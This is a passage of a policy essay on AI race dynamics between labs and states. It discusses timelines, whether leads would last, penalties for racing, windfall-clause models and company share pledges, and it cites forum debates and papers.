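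OpenAI's spending on safety shows both effects. The company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to the team working on its automated researcher. Such a large commitment made most sense for a company that expected very powerful AI fairly soon. According to a Fortune report that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, OpenAI did not keep the promise, and it disbanded the team in 2024. Competition could explain this, but so could customers' demand for the same chips or a change of mind about the plan.

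Even a lab that keeps its promises does less safety work per model in a race. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. The lab would have to double its spending on safety just to do the same work on each generation. If it halved its spending instead, it would do a quarter of the work. (This assumes that better AI does not speed up safety research by as much as it speeds up everything else.)

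Short timelines also affect safety work outside the labs. Elmore (2025), who leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, complains in *Enough about AI timelines* that people abandon good projects that would have their greatest effect in 2029 and look for faster ones, which are often worse. Elmore has seen people rule out a doctorate for the same reason. However, a commenter called tlevin points out that short timelines weaken the case for philanthropists to save their money for later, so some safety work would get more funding.

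### Whether people who expect AGI soon are more careful

Another commenter on Elmore's post, titotal, feared that investors who learned that AGI was near, but not that it was dangerous, would rush to fund the race. Ben West, who had recently published research related to timelines, had shared this worry, but he had since found that getting people to take short timelines seriously was almost the same as getting them to care about the risks.

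West thought that the investors titotal meant believed something milder, such as that AI companies would earn a hundred times as much within five years. In his experience, few people both believed that AI companies could soon impose a worldwide dictatorship and were untroubled by it. Venture capitalists who accepted the milder belief mostly wanted to fund start-ups that build on other companies' models, because they could not afford to invest in the big labs. He also noticed no jump in Nvidia's share price when his paper came out.

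This is one person's impression, and West acknowledged that the people who contacted him were probably not typical. People who already worry about AI may be more inclined to believe that it is coming soon, in which case the forecast did not cause the worry. Worry also does not always lead to restraint, as Coxon's account of the labs suggests.

Still, if West is even partly right, persuading people that AGI is distant would also make them less worried about it. Less worry would hardly affect choices that depend mostly on rivals, but it could do harm where fear of the technology is the main reason people are careful, as may be the case with security and automated research.

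### Which beliefs people can honestly change

A belief in short timelines may be true. Labs can see their own unreleased models, so outsiders who argue that AGI is distant will often know less than the people they hope to persuade. In April 2025, people could still honestly disagree about timelines. In a podcast quoted under Elmore's post, the researcher Ege Erdil expected about 35 years to pass before AI greatly accelerated economic growth, and thought his colleague Matthew Barnett might say 15 or 20. But someone who argues for long timelines in order to slow the race, rather than because the evidence supports them, is misleading people.

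If the deception worked, it would also leave governments unprepared. Clark lists several measures that would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2040, including independent testing organisations and better monitoring of the economy. A government that expected no powerful AI before 2060 would have little reason to pay for them yet. Falsely predicting that powerful AI is near can also do harm, since people may ignore later warnings from someone who predicted a disaster that didn't come.

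Small corrections to forecasts are honest but may not change decisions much. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who also replied to Elmore, thought decisions depended on whether AGI was two, five or twenty years away, but often not on finer distinctions. Kokotajlo's forecast in 2025, for example, moved by only a couple of years.

It would be better to try to change the belief in decisive advantage than beliefs about timelines. Nobody has yet observed such an advantage from AI, so the labs' private knowledge is less relevant. Doubting the advantage is also no reason to think that AI is harmless.

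### Whether a lead would last

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that leads in AI disappear because knowledge leaks. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some of its models on Meta's, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with its models, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

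Their best example is o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, released in September 2024. OpenAI revealed little about how it worked, but by moving quickly it showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, which helped DeepSeek produce a comparable model four months later.

Some technologies do not leak like this. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries or companies have for decades kept their lead in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. They think these leads rest on factories, huge investments and skills that are hard to write down, while AI advances spread through papers, paid access to models and people changing jobs. But AI also needs factories and huge investments to make chips and data centres, and Arbel and Tokson say American policymakers may be right to seek a lasting lead in these.

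Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise further doubts about whether a technical lead can be turned into domination. Military strength depends partly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has advanced too slowly for anyone to assume that AI could quickly build them. They also cite evidence of diminishing returns to extra data and computing power, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it.

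The main reply is that a four-month lead might be enough if AI can improve itself, as Aschenbrenner expects. Whether it would be enough depends on how the improvement proceeds. The next table uses invented numbers to show how many times as capable the leader is when two labs go through the same process, starting four months apart.

| | Month 4 | Month 7½ |
|---|---|---|
| **Each doubling takes twice as long as the last (1, 2, 4 months and so on)** | 4.8 | 1.9 |
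| **Every doubling takes one month** | 16 | 16 |
| **Each doubling takes half as long as the last (4, 2, 1 months and so on)** | 2 | 8.7 |

In the first case, the follower soon nearly catches up. In the second, it stays behind by a factor of 16 while the process lasts. In the third, the leader's advantage would grow without limit by month eight, though in reality something would run out first.

Arbel and Tokson expect something like the first case. They note that diminishing returns are normal in technology, and that chips, industrial capacity and electricity will eventually limit what software can do. People who expect the third case can answer that an AI system might keep finding more efficient ways to train its successors without new chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible and call the size of future leads an open question.

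The examples of leaks are also less convincing for a lab that keeps its best system to itself, because Google published its design, Meta gave its models away, and OpenAI sold access to its models. A rival can't distil a model it can't use. It could still steal the model or hire the people who built it, and the labs' weak security makes theft plausible, but a thief would also need enough chips to run the model.

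Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give another answer, which applies even if an intelligence explosion is likely. The leader gains a decisive advantage only if it keeps control of the AI, and very rapid progress makes that harder. Suppose self-improvement has a 60% chance of producing a decisive lead, and the leader then has a 50% chance of keeping control, so the chance of obtaining the advantage is 30%. This should make winning less attractive, but it may not reassure someone who fears that a rival will try anyway.

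A critic can argue that a decisive lead is uncertain and perhaps unlikely, but can't rule it out. Even a modest change in beliefs about such a lead might matter. In Roussel and colleagues' model, expecting the loser to keep 30% of the prize was enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. But the effect on risky choices would be uneven. A lab that expected a smaller prize would have less reason to rush its tests, but it might also spend less on protecting its discoveries if it concluded that they would leak whatever it did.

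### Penalties for racing

A government can also leave these beliefs alone and change what labs or states gain by acting on them. Gan's common rule does this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour several kinds of international agreement. States could agree not to build AGI for now, or they could leave its development unlimited but require safety tests and monitoring. If the parties would lose more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it, careful developers would no longer be at a disadvantage.

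They distinguish verification, which reveals whether the others are complying, from enforcement, which penalizes those that don't. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state gains 1 by racing if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races. A penalty above 1 therefore makes mutual restraint stable, and a penalty above 2 makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalties must be twice as large.

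Beliefs still affect how large the penalty must be. If a state thinks that racing alone is worth 20 instead of 4, because the winner will dominate the world, a penalty it is sure to face must exceed 17 instead of 1 to make mutual restraint stable. If the chance of punishment is only 50%, the penalty must exceed 34. The state may also expect to escape punishment altogether once it has won. Doubts about decisive advantage would therefore make an agreement easier to enforce, even if they were too weak to end the race by themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point but concede that there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough. Slow inspections to verify compliance can also make restraint harder when rivals distrust each other.

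Limiting the speed of AI development would not prevent every risky choice either. A lab that thought its models were harmless might still test them too briefly and secure them poorly, so a government would need separate rules for testing and security.

### Sharing the prize

Another way to reduce the reward for racing is to make the winner share it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away much of any extremely large profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's annual output, then 1% of any further profits up to 1% of output, 20% up to 10% of output, and 50% beyond that. In the paper's example, a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion.

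Such a promise costs little when the company makes it, because the company will probably never earn so much. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the present cost at $649 million for a company with a 1% chance of the profits in their example. They think the promise would therefore be legal under American corporate law, where courts judge such decisions by what managers could expect at the time.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tested whether the clause, proposed as a way to spread wealth, would also make a race safer. In its model, each company chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that company wins. Safety slows a company down, and the company with the highest capability minus safety wins. Every company knows how capable the others are. The leader's safety is therefore limited to its lead over the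 next company divided by how much the companies mind losing to each other.

Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and each company thinks a rival's victory would be half as bad as a disaster. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Now suppose both companies promise to give part of the prize to causes they quite like, so that giving away the whole prize would be only a fifth as bad as a disaster. The table applies Bova and colleagues' formulas to these invented numbers, on a scale where a safe victory in which the winner keeps everything is worth 1.

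| Share of the prize given away | Chance of disaster | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 60% | 0.40 |
| **5%** | 58% | 0.41 |
| **10%** | 56% | 0.43 |
| **50%** | 28% | 0.65 |
| **66%** | 0% | 0.87 |

The leader gains by giving away two thirds of the prize because it is much more likely to survive to enjoy the rest. Giving away a small share achieves little. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, the company gives away just under 10% of its profits, and under their schedule it would have to earn about 16% of the world's output before it gave away 30%. A clause meant to slow a race would have to commit the company to giving away much more.

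Bova and colleagues find that companies that would gain by signing would sign however likely they think transformative AI is, because the promise costs nothing if the profits never come. They therefore don't have to change their minds about timelines first. Companies also tend to become more willing to sign as the race becomes more dangerous. But a leader has nothing to gain from signing if it is so far ahead that it can already develop AI with full safety.

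The model has important limits. It assumes that there is a single winner and that companies can buy complete safety, and it does not cover states. The clause also takes effect only if every competitor signs, and the winner might become powerful enough to ignore it. The clause is therefore more credible when the prize is an ordinary commercial one than when it is a decisive strategic advantage, which many people in the race say they fear.

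The result also depends on who chooses where the money goes. Larks, a forum writer, warns in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that a company's chief executive would probably decide. Without a clause, a chief executive who owns 10% of a company with a profit of 100 gets 10. If the company must give away half its profit and the chief executive picks the causes, they keep 5 and direct another 50. This makes winning more attractive to them and losing to a rival with opposite politics worse. Larks suggests that all the companies agree on the same beneficiaries in advance, though none of the possible beneficiaries seems ideal.

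### What the labs have offered to share

In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund within the company, if its stockholders approved. It ruled out using the fund for lobbying or political campaigns. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that the AI companies had not decided who would choose the beneficiaries or how open such schemes would be. When Anthropic went public in November, investors valued it at $1.5 trillion, which would make the 5% worth about $75 billion. Its seven co-founders say they will also give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

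These gifts are very large but a poor substitute for a windfall clause as a way to slow a race. Together they come to about an eighth of the company, a share that doesn't rise with profits and that no rival has to match. If the founders choose the causes themselves, they may care just as much about winning.

Sam Altman's idea came closer in one respect, because a rule for every company would not put any one of them at a disadvantage. In July 2026 he was suggesting that all the leading AI companies give 5% of their shares to American sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report that Moon (2026) describes in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. But 5% barely changes the result in Bova and colleagues' model, and a Chinese lab would gain nothing from a fund for Americans. O'Keefe and colleagues had hoped that a clause could spread its benefits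 internationally and so make competition between countries less hostile.

### When a remedy needs the beliefs

Some of the measures that change incentives work only while people hold the beliefs behind the race. The clearest case is mutual assured AI malfunction, a deterrence scheme that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. Any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the threat is credible only if each state believes its rivals think superintelligence would be decisive or extremely dangerous. A government that no longer believed either of these things would have no reason to attack a data centre, and its rivals would stop fearing that it might. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that the scheme could lead to war by mistake, and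 that it would probably last only until better algorithms and chips made large data centres unnecessary.

A speed limit needs political support, which may also depend on what people think is coming. Tlevin argued that well-supported forecasts had helped draw governments' attention to AGI when they had many other problems. Elmore would instead tell the public that AI is dangerous, without giving dates that invite quibbles and panic, and considers a pause a good policy under a wide range of timelines. Another commenter, calebp, doubts this, because a campaign for a pause has to decide how fast to spend its money and judge whether an alarming accident is likely to come in time to help.

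If tlevin is right, a campaign that persuaded governments that AGI was distant could do more harm than good. The labs might slow down a little if they believed it, but governments would be less willing to impose a limit on all of them. Doubts about decisive advantage are less likely to have this effect. A government that expects powerful and hazardous AI soon, but thinks no country could use it to rule the others, still has reason to want a limit and has less to fear from accepting one.
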